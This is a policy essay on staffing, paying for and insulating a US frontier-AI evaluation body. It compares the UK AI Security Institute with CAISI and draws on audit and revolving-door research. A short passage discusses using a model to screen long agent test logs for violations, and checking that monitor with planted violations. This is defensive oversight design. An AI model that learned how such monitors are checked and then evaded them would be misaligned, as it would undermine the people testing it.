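The UK headcount comes from *Director AISI*, the AI Security Institute's June 2026 job advert. A Bloomberg column in Mint reports that the institute's technical staff include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and that many recruits took a pay cut.

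The British government pays technical staff at its AI Security Institute more than ordinary civil servants by adding a "technical allowance" to their base salary. The institute's *Expression of Interest* lists a base of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395 at the highest level. The allowance nearly doubles the salary without changing the civil service pay scale, but the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. The total of £145,000 is the same as in a 2025 advert reposted by the jobs site Jobijoba.

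Instead of company pay, the institute mostly offers a job that a certain kind of researcher would find better. Its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, advertises early access to several companies' models, plenty of computing power, opportunities to publish and direct influence on government. A researcher at OpenAI normally sees only OpenAI's unreleased models. The influence seems real, since the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. These are recruitment claims and deserve some suspicion, but some of them must have appealed to the people who accepted less money to work there.

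The institute also made it easy to apply. Technical candidates send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs and sponsor their visas. Its London location also helped, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters there and its engineers could change jobs without moving. According to an older AI Security Institute page, the institute already had senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind when it had just over 30 technical staff. Those early hires probably made later ones easier, because good researchers like to work with other good researchers.

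The arrangement has weak points. When the US government cut off the institute's access to new American models in September, it also threatened one of the main reasons to work there. The careers page still quotes Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, but identifies them as the former chief scientist and former research director. The institute had an interim director from September 2025 and was still advertising for a permanent one the following June, at a salary of £100,000 to £162,500. The advert asks the director to stay at least three years, but this is not a contractual requirement.

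The EU AI Office has had less freedom in hiring. It recruited technology specialists on temporary contracts of at most six years, and EU staff rules generally restrict such posts to citizens of member states. Its headcount is a poor measure of its ability to test models, because enforcing a law takes many people who never run a test. It is unclear how many of its staff could evaluate a frontier model themselves.

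### CAISSI in 2026

CAISI started the year with a small technical staff. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes them as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on making models behave as intended. But Congress gave the centre only $10 million for the fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought the year's total to about $15 million, while UK AISI has almost six times as much.

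In April the White House removed the new director, former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency that houses the centre, has also been the centre's acting director.

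Meanwhile the centre was becoming less visible to the public. The Commerce Department announced its new testing agreements on 5 May. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reports that the announcement was gone from the department's website less than a week later. A Wall Street Journal article, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, attributes the removal to White House officials who were still completing the June executive order. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among those who told the centre to stop publishing while agencies implemented the signed order. Some officials resented this because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

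The ban on publishing seems to have had exceptions. The centre's page at NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the instruction to stop publishing. If the exception covers only foreign models, Americans now learn less about the domestic models they mostly use than about foreign ones.

The centre also had little say in the June dispute over Anthropic's models. Its staff apparently tested one of them days before the shutdown, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended on cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders competing to influence the president.

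In October The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions, so the terms of the arrangement are unclear.

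Being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention, but it could also let political staff soften a finding before anyone outside sees it. For a researcher deciding whether to apply, the immediate problem is that nobody knows who the next director will be or whether the work will be published.

Influence and the chance to publish matter more than salary in recruiting technical staff. At about $1.30 to the pound, UK AISI's top technical package is worth about $190,000, which is close to what the American government can already pay. The American centre, CAISI, faces a larger gap with company salaries because they are higher in San Francisco than in London. But Britain has hired over 100 technical people at these rates by offering access, influence and the chance to publish. In a single year, CAISI lost much of its ability to offer influence and the chance to publish.

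A bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would make the centre more secure by writing it into law and authorising $20 million a year. He thinks it will eventually need about $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly what the work would cost. Transformer also reports that a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million.

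### Pay limits and ways round them

The ordinary federal pay scale is capped at a little under $200,000 in 2026. In late 2025, OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness, who would run its testing for severe risks, at $555,000 plus shares. Most of the company's testers earn less than that, but the body would need to fill much the same job at about a third of the salary and with no shares.

Congress could give the body its own pay scale, as it has done for the SEC and other financial regulators, which compete with banks for staff. The cost would be modest if only staff with rare experience received the higher rate. Twenty engineers at $600,000 each, including benefits, would cost $12 million a year. This is more than CAISSI's whole allocation and about an eighth of what Obernolte expects it to need. It would be politically awkward to pay these engineers more than the president's $400,000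 salary.

OpenAI recommends hiring powers like those the Commerce Department used for the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The department quickly needed people who could negotiate with semiconductor companies, and it hired many from finance and industry. CAISI is part of the same department, whose personnel staff already know how to use such powers. But these powers do not protect staff from losing their jobs later, and the CHIPS office lost many of its people in the cuts of early 2025.

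NASA has had a more durable hiring power since 1958. Its founding law lets the administrator appoint up to 425 scientists, engineers and administrators outside the normal civil service procedures. A manager can choose a known expert without waiting for a general competition, and the fixed number discourages the agency from filling ordinary jobs this way. But the law caps their pay slightly above the ordinary maximum, so copying it would mainly help an AI body hire faster.

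Borrowing biologists and statisticians from universities may work better than hiring them. A 1970 law allows a university to lend someone to a federal agency for up to two years, extendable by two more. The university can keep paying the person's normal salary and have the agency reimburse it, which avoids the federal limit on pay. The agency gets an expert who would not have left a tenured post, but the expert leaves just as they have become familiar with the work.

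Companies are the obvious source of engineers, and Kratsios told Congress that the centre should recruit talented people for "tours of duty". The US Digital Service, founded in 2014 and since renamed the US DOGE Service, pioneered such tours in government technology. Its recruits serve for two years and can usually renew for another two (Federal News Network, *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers*, 2026). The administration's newer Tech Force has hired nearly 500 engineers, but it aims at people early in their careers, according to FedScoop's *After broad workforce cuts, Treasury unit looks to add new IT talent*. An AI body would need more senior engineers. Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, might help. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) lists him among that force's leaders.

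Short tours suit engineers because their knowledge of frontier models goes out of date anyway, but a staff made up only of engineers on short tours would be hard to sustain. If 60 evaluators each stayed for two years, the body would have to replace 30 every year, more than three times the number of new AI PhD graduates who entered government in 2024. It would also keep losing the people who remembered why each threshold was chosen. The statisticians, the inspectors and whoever maintains the tests should therefore be permanent staff, working alongside the rotating engineers. People who plan to return to a developer also need strict conflict-of-interest rules.

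The Energy Department's national laboratories can supply people faster than a hiring programme can. They employ specialists in nuclear and biological weapons with security clearances. Contractors run most of the laboratories, so staff pay there does not follow the federal scale. CAISI already borrows expertise this way through a task force on national security testing, which drew on more than ten agencies by May 2026, including the Defense and Energy Departments, according to the trade blog Tech Jack Solutions' *US CAISI TRAINS Taskforce Reaches 10-Agency Milestone* (2026). Borrowed staff still answer to their home agency, which may recall them when the body is busiest.

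Scholarships are the slowest method and probably the cheapest. The government already pays for some cybersecurity degrees in return for a period of public service, and graduates who don't serve must repay the money. A similar scheme for AI testing would take at least two years to produce its first recruits. It would need guaranteed posts, because some recent cybersecurity graduates who owed service struggled to find government jobs during the hiring cuts.

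Those cuts have also hurt every other method. Federal News Network puts the government's net loss of technology workers under the current administration at about 16,700. Some of them might return to work on frontier AI, but they have good reason to ask how long the job will last.

### How many evaluators the body needs

Suppose developers release 30 frontier models a year and the body tests each one for four kinds of risk. The American centre's 2024 tests of a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about this broad. According to Brookings, they covered biology, cyberattack, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Suppose also that testing a model for each risk takes three evaluators four weeks, and that an evaluator works 44 weeks a year after holidays, illness and training.

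Each model then takes 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 evaluator-weeks, and 30 models take 1,440. Dividing by 44 gives about 33 evaluators.

That number would be enough only if releases were spread evenly over the year. If five models arrived in the same month, the body would need 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 evaluators working at once. Allowing for normal leave, it would have to employ about 71 to have 60 present on average.

A staff of 33, with about 28 at work on a typical day, could fully handle only two models at once. If models arrived at random, three or more would be under review about 40% of the time, and five or more about 8% of the time. Releases probably cluster more than random arrivals would, because companies like to answer a rival's launch with their own.

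The costs in the table are these staff numbers multiplied by an assumed $300,000 a person, which covers a salary near the federal limit, benefits, office space and travel.

| Staffing | Evaluators | Yearly cost | Share of CAISSI's $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average workload | 33 | $9.9 million | 99% |
| Five models at once, nobody on leave | 60 | $18 million | 180% |
| Five models at once, normal leave | 71 | $21.3 million | 213% |

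Paying even the smallest technical staff would use up CAISSI's allocation, leaving nothing for lawyers or computing. Obernolte's $20 million would not quite cover the largest. The body would also need non-technical staff, who make up about half of UK AISI. The NRC keeps two resident inspectors at a nuclear plant, and the same number at each of six developers would add 12 people. Including computing, $100 million a year looks like a reasonable estimate for the whole body.

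The body would have enough work for all 71 evaluators, although the average review workload would need only 33 of them, or about 46% of their combined working time. They would spend the rest replacing tests, which become saturated within months, and examining the models that companies use only internally. About a third of the 71, or 24 people, would need experience at a frontier developer. Recruiting that many would be difficult, though UK AISI's record suggests it is possible.

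### What automation would change

Software could do much of this work. UK AISI has published its testing framework, Inspect, which researchers around the world already use, so a new body would not have to write its own from scratch. If automation halved the time people spend on each review, the average requirement would fall from 33 evaluators to about 17, and the number needed to review five models at once would fall from 60 to 30. But AI is also speeding up AI development, and if releases doubled to 60 a year, the average requirement would return to 33.

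The original estimate is possible only with some automation. Sayash Kapoor of the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how to test AI agents, told the Associated Press that checking the final result is not enough. An agent may book the right flight but make a serious mistake in the process, which only a review of every step would reveal.

People cannot read the full transcripts of a long cyber test themselves. One run on UK AISI's simulated networks can use 100 million tokens. Much of this is the model rereading earlier text, so suppose that only 1% is new, or about 750,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 50 hours to read a single run. The three evaluators assigned to that risk have about 480 hours between them in four weeks, which is enough to read about ten runs, but ruling out a 1% success rate takes about 300 runs.

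A model would therefore have to read the logs and pass the suspicious parts to a person. Checking the model's work would be a new job. The evaluators could hide known violations in a set of logs and count how many the model found. If it found 95 out of 100, they would have some idea of how much it was missing, at least for violations like the ones they had planted. They should also avoid using a model from the developer under review. Automation would save testers time but increase the demand for engineers and statisticians who understand how automated graders fail, and these are among the hardest people to hire.

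### Clearances and citizenship

The government's tests of cyberattack ability are classified, so people without clearance cannot work on them, however well they know the models. Clearance checks can also delay hiring, as they have at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects American networks. The agency lost about a third of its staff and has since waived its own hiring limits, but about 250 recruits were still waiting for clearance in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*.

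Clearance delays do the most damage to short tours. An engineer who comes for two years and waits eight months for clearance spends a third of the tour unable to see the classified tests. The body could start the check as soon as it makes an offer and give new staff unclassified work in the meantime. Similarly, UK AISI requires only a basic check at first for many technical jobs, though it prefers people who could qualify for a higher one. People usually need to have lived in Britain for at least two years to qualify for the middle levels and at least ten for the highest.

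Citizenship is a harder barrier in the United States. A NIST notice for an AI research scientist at the centre requires American citizenship, whereas UK AISI can hire almost anyone for a technical role. American frontier developers employ many foreigners, including the Anthropic staff whom the June order barred from using their company's models. A citizens-only rule therefore excludes part of the small group with the right experience. Congress could allow the body to hire permanent residents for unclassified testing. The centre also has arrangements for guest researchers, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, though a guest would be a poor choice to sign a verdict that a developer might challenge in court.

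### Computers for the tests

The evaluators will need a lot of computing power. UK AISI warned in July that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). At an assumed $5 per million tokens, 300 full-length runs of the cyber test would cost $150,000 per model, or $4.5 million a year for 30 models.

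Most tests can run on the developer's own machines, but some should not, because they may contain information that the government would not show to a company, such as a test of whether a model can help design a biological weapon. OpenAI suggests that CAISSI get classified computing from its own machines, other agencies or commercial providers. The Energy Department is the most promising partner, since it has both secure facilities and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. Sharing its machines would be cheaper than building new ones, provided the body was guaranteed time on them when several models needed testing at once. If CAISSI spent its present allocation on 33 evaluators, it would have about $100,000 left, which would not pay for the cyber test on even one model.

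## Paying for the body and limiting conflicts of interest

A budget of about $100 million a year is small next to what frontier developers spend. It is harder to find funding that nobody can threaten to withdraw. A developer that pays its own examiners can hint that it might stop, and Congress or the president can do the same to an agency that depends on them for money.

### Who can cut off the money

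| Source of money | Who can cut it off | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | Congress, by voting for less or failing to vote; the president, by vetoing a budget or slowing the spending | Politicians punish an unwelcome finding |
| Compulsory fees set by law | Congress, by changing the law; the body's own head, by not collecting them | Companies bargain over the body's methods whenever the law needs renewing |
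| Voluntary industry contributions | Any contributor, at any time | Staff avoid findings that would offend a large contributor |
| Pooled fund that assigns evaluators | The companies if payment is optional, Congress if it is compulsory | Whoever runs the pool favours lenient evaluators |

A compulsory levy could be small. If the covered developers together earned $100 billion a year from AI, a levy of 0.1% would pay for the whole body. Brundage and colleagues think a small levy could support many more auditors, though they say there is too little evidence to recommend any one funding model. A levy on revenue would also avoid the hourly charges that Trump criticised the NRC for.

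The main weakness of a levy is that only about six companies would pay it. If the largest supplied 40% of the money and disputed its bill, the body could be $40 million a year short until a court ruled. The body would need a reserve, perhaps equal to a full year's spending. FINRA needs a reserve less because it collects from thousands of firms.

A permanent source of income can still fail if the body's head declines the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, draws its money from the Federal Reserve without an annual vote in Congress, and the Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, a Trump appointee, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next instalment. Congress could prevent this at an AI body by making the payments automatic.

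Voluntary contributions from AI companies are the weakest source of funding because the companies can withdraw access to their models as well as their money. Insurers could pay for evaluations instead, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer's losses are capped at the policy limit, so it has little financial reason to care how much harm a disaster does beyond that point.

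### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on pooled funds comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which since 1996 has required many of its more polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. The plants hired and paid the auditors, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict on paper, since the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

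Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that should have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant. At that price, many auditors probably did not take all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator over two years. Their sample was all 473 plants that had to submit these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's largest cities. They picked about half of the plants at random and made four changes for them:

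- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover honest work and a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

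The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the colleges also took readings at some of those plants so the researchers could compare the two groups.

Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. They reported 7% of plants over the limit for fine particles in the air, but the backchecks showed 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings for this pollutant fell just under the limit, compared with about a fifth of the backcheck readings.

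The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Better auditors cannot be the whole explanation, because some auditors worked in both groups at once and reported more truthfully at plants where the pool paid them than at plants that paid them directly.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower about six months after the last audit. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the research network that supported the trial, gives the reduction as 28%. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few plants in the other group had extremely high readings. When the researchers capped those readings, the difference fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

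Almost all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This fits the way the regulator used its powers, which gave plants just over the limit little to fear from an honest report. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit.

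The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because the reformed plants got all four at once. Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have done much, since auditors could have taken the extra money without changing how they audited. With backchecks alone, auditors would still have had a reason to seek a reputation for leniency. The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but call those figures tentative. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. According to J-PAL, software now chooses the auditor and the plant pays a fixed price.

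### Whether the result would carry over to AI

An AI body could copy the pool and the random assignment fairly easily. Developers would pay the levy, and the body would randomly assign an evaluator to each model. A developer that disliked METR's last report could not hire a more lenient evaluator. But several conditions that helped in Gujarat are missing.

Chemists agree on how to measure pollution, so a large gap between an auditor's reading and the backcheck was good evidence of a false report. But two honest AI evaluators can disagree widely because one built better tools for the model. A bonus for matching the backcheck would penalise an evaluator who had found an ability that the second team missed, so a flat fee would be safer. The body could ask evaluators to explain any large disagreement, then use the backchecks to decide who stays in the pool.

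Gujarat also had far more auditors to choose from, with forty-two audit firms taking part in the first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety testing of frontier AI. Their organisations tend to specialise, as Apollo Research does in deception and SecureBio in biological risks. Drawing lots among specialists in one danger might leave the body with only two or three groups to choose from. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. An AI evaluator might stay with one developer for two years and then move to another.

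Most importantly, honest reports reduced pollution because the regulator could act on them. A developer that received a bad report under the White House Accord would still decide for itself how to respond.

### Credit ratings and drug-review fees

Credit-rating agencies are still mostly paid by the companies and banks whose bonds they grade, as Gujarat's auditors were once paid by the firms they audited. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave high grades to many mortgage securities that later failed. The Council on Foreign Relations article on AI regulators calls this payment arrangement the closest comparison to AI companies paying their own evaluators.

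Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that measured the bias. Griffin and Tang found that, at one agency that rated bundles of debt, the staff who monitored the ratings were more accurate than the staff who issued them and dealt with the business side. The gap between the two groups predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors, and found that their ratings of a company differed more when the first agency probably had more business to lose. Neither study assigned companies to agencies at random, so something else may explain part of the difference. Dependence on large customers would be worse in AI, where an evaluator might get a third of its income from one developer.

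Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies for reviewing their products. The fee is now more than $4 million for a full application. Companies must pay it whatever the FDA decides, and they cannot choose their reviewers. The FDA used the money to hire more staff, typical review times roughly halved within a decade, and patients got useful medicines sooner.

The companies have more influence over how the FDA works than over any single decision. The law expires every five years, next in September 2027, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates review deadlines with the industry. If Congress did not renew the law, the FDA would lose the money for much of its reviewing staff, so the agency has a strong reason to reach an agreement.

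In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. FDA staff disputed the analysis. Even if the finding is right, the deadlines may have caused the problems rather than the fees, since a publicly funded agency can also rush to meet a deadline. For AI, Congress could avoid the bargaining by making the levy permanent and setting the deadlines itself. It should also copy the rule in the FDA's fee law that lets the agency collect fees only if its ordinary public funding stays above a minimum. This makes it harder for Congress to let industry money replace public money.

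### How to notice a funder's influence

A funder rarely has to ask for a particular verdict, because staff worried about next year's budget may drop a difficult test or soften a sentence on their own. To catch this, the body could store each team's draft before managers see it, and log every later change with the reason and the name of the person who asked for it. GAO could compare the drafts with the final versions every year, and investigate if most of the changes helped the largest funder or a company close to the president.

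Gujarat's auditors also left evidence in their readings, which clustered just under the limit. If a red line were a 50% success rate and many models scored between 45% and 49%, the body should find out why. Developers might have legitimately stopped training a little short of the limit, or evaluators might have given up a little early on getting higher scores.

Backchecks by a second team would help, but frontier AI produces few cases to check. Testing thirty models a year for four dangers each would produce 120 verdicts, and a 20% sample would give 24 backchecks. If the original teams were unbiased, they would be more lenient than the second team about half the time. They would be more lenient in 18 or more of the 24 cases only about 1% of the time, so that result would be a clear warning. But if the teams were mildly biased and more lenient 60% of the time, the body would see such a result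 in only about one year in ten. To detect a mild bias, it would have to combine several years of results, and by then the methods and staff would have changed.

### Officials who later join the companies

The prospect of a better-paid job can influence an official as much as the budget can. According to Chicago Booth, former SEC staff filed 789 notices over five years saying they planned to represent companies before the agency, sometimes within days of leaving. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether such moves change officials' decisions.

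*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studied more than a million American patent applications. Many patent examiners leave to join the law firms that file applications. These examiners had granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms in the same postal district, where they might have hoped to work. The favouritism was strongest in years when firms were hiring.

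The patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, so examiners could not have chosen the best applications from their future employers. The patents they granted to those firms also seem to have been worse, since later patents cited them 21% to 27% less often. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that nobody needed to strike a deal, since examiners who merely avoided annoying a possible employer would produce the same pattern.

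In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. About 31% left for private law firms. By contrast, those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher while at the SEC. Damages were 28% higher at the 75th percentile of firm specialisation in this defence work than in the middle of the range. These lawyers were also somewhat more likely to refer the case for criminal prosecution and to charge the chief executive personally.

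Some outcomes, however, were weaker when these lawyers worked in Washington, close to senior officials, or when they later joined firms with many former SEC staff. The researchers also could not see cases that the SEC never brought, where leniency would be easiest to hide. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) still described the research on SEC staff as inconclusive.

Both findings can be true because employers hire former officials for different reasons. A law firm that defends clients against the SEC wants someone who knows how to build a strong case, and an SEC lawyer can show that skill by winning cases publicly. A patent examiner makes many small decisions with little supervision or outside scrutiny, and the firm handling the application benefits directly from each grant.

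Tabakovic and Wollmann compared each examiner's treatment of a future employer with the same examiner's treatment of other firms, while deHaan and colleagues mainly compared lawyers with one another. Comparing people with one another can miss favoritism toward a single company. Suppose a tester at an AI body reports a serious problem in 40% of models from each of five developers but only 20% from a sixth, where she hopes to work. If all six submit the same number of models, her overall rate is about 37%. She looks tougher than a colleague who reports problems in 30% of models from every developer, even though she is lenient toward the sixth.

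Like the patent examiners, staff of an AI body could be reviewing their next employer. This would be true of nearly every case, because there are only about six frontier developers. But developers also hire people who are good at finding flaws, and a tester who exposes a serious one gains a reputation that rivals will pay for. The body can encourage staff to seek that reputation by having teams make the decisions, naming the team members and publishing their reasons.

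### What conflict rules cost

| Rule | What it prevents | Cost in recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of shares in all AI developers | Profit from approving a company's model or delaying a rival's | High for people with shares they cannot yet sell |
| Recusal from a former employer's models | Loyalty to old colleagues, or a grudge against them | Low, but the body loses the person who knows those systems best |
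| Waiting period before joining a developer | Leniency in the hope of a job | High, because developers are the main employers |
| Public register of interests and later jobs | Nothing directly, but outsiders can look for patterns | Low, though some people will object to publishing their finances |
| Ban on company secondees deciding cases | An employer's direct hold over a verdict | Moderate, because fewer current experts can judge models |

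Suppose an engineer at a frontier developer owns $600,000 of its shares and has another $900,000 in unvested shares, which she will receive in equal parts over three years if she stays. The body offers her $200,000 a year for two years.

She can probably sell the shares she owns, though if the company is private she may need the company's permission. Federal ethics rules can let officials postpone the tax when they have to sell to avoid a conflict. The main problem is the unvested shares, because she normally loses them if she resigns, and $900,000 is more than twice what the body would pay her over the two years.

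The company could offer to let her shares keep vesting while she is away, but then $900,000 of her pay would depend on its success while she judged frontier models. Recusing herself from decisions about the company's own models would not solve this, because blocking a rival's model could also raise the value of her shares. The body could instead compensate her for giving up the shares, but doing so for all 24 evaluators with company experience would cost $21.6 million, slightly more than employing all 71 evaluators for a year.

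It would be better for the company to replace the unvested shares with a fixed sum of cash on the day she leaves. A trustee would pay it out on the original vesting dates, whatever she decided at the body. She would no longer gain from a higher share price, but she might still feel grateful to the company, so she should not work on its models for at least a year. Federal law generally prevents outsiders from adding to an official's salary, so Congress would need to write an exception. The company might also refuse. The simplest solution is to recruit people who have already left, or whose share awards have nearly finished vesting.

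A waiting period afterwards would cost her more. If a developer would pay her $600,000 a year and a university $200,000, a one-year ban on joining any developer would cost her $400,000. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn that such bans can keep talented people out of public service, and that the hope of a private job may make officials work harder. They do not think their findings justify a ban.

Narrower bans have gaps. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's head of enforcement, left for a law firm, he could not appear before the agency for a year. But POGO, a watchdog group, pointed out that he could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes. An AI body could close that gap by barring former staff for a year from any work on getting a model through its review, whether or not they contact the body. They could still take other research jobs at a developer. This would hurt recruitment much less than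 a complete ban, though the body would have trouble checking what former staff did inside the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods both for people who leave a developer to become auditors and for those who move the other way. For the body's own staff, a long wait before joining would waste the recent knowledge that made them worth hiring. It is enough for them to sell their shares and recuse themselves from work on their former employer's models.

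If the body published its register of who worked on each model and where they went next, researchers could run the same kind of test on the body that Tabakovic and Wollmann ran on the patent office. They would not have to piece together careers from court records, legal directories and freedom-of-information requests, as deHaan and colleagues did for lawyers. The small number of models would limit what researchers could prove, but staff would know that their career moves were being examined.

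Secondees, whom a company lends to the body and expects back, need the strictest rule because the company still controls their careers. They could help build tools and explain how their company's systems work. They should not score a model, see secret tests or vote on a verdict, even when the model is a rival's.

### Separate funding for standards, tools and evaluations

In a Council on Foreign Relations article, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy propose splitting the work into three parts, with separate organisations and funding for each. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

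Under their plan, no money from AI companies could influence the standards for what counts as safe and as properly tested. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons, and lend people to build it. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would evaluate the models. For example, RAND could contribute experience of classified research and the Center for Democracy & Technology knowledge of civil rights. Each funding agreement would run for several years and guarantee access to models, including internal ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw its funding or the access.

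The plan is right to apply its strictest protection to setting the standard, because a company that influences the standard makes every later verdict more lenient, not just the verdict of one evaluation. Pairing money with access is also sensible, but a contract does not replace a legal right to access.

Testing software is less neutral than the plan assumes. If the shared software gives models poor tools or too few attempts, every evaluator who relies on it will underestimate what the models can do. Companies that paid for the software might never ask for weak tests, but they would have little reason to fund improvements that made their models look more dangerous. The organisation that writes the standards should specify how the software must perform, and evaluators should be free to use their own software as well.

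The article does not say outright who would pay the evaluators, the question the Gujarat trial addressed. A compulsory levy on developers could pay them. The money would go into a pool, and the public body would assign the evaluators and have other teams recheck a sample of their work. Congress could fund the standards from general taxation. They would cost far less than the testing, so it would be easier to set aside several years' money in advance. RAND already does much of its work for the government, so the pool's rules would also have to cover government pressure.

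Splitting the work can make it unclear who is responsible for a mistake. If a dangerous model passed, the evaluators could blame the standard, its writers could blame the software, and the engineers could say they had built what the others asked for. Congress would need to make one public body responsible for the final decision and give it the power to reject work from any of the three groups.
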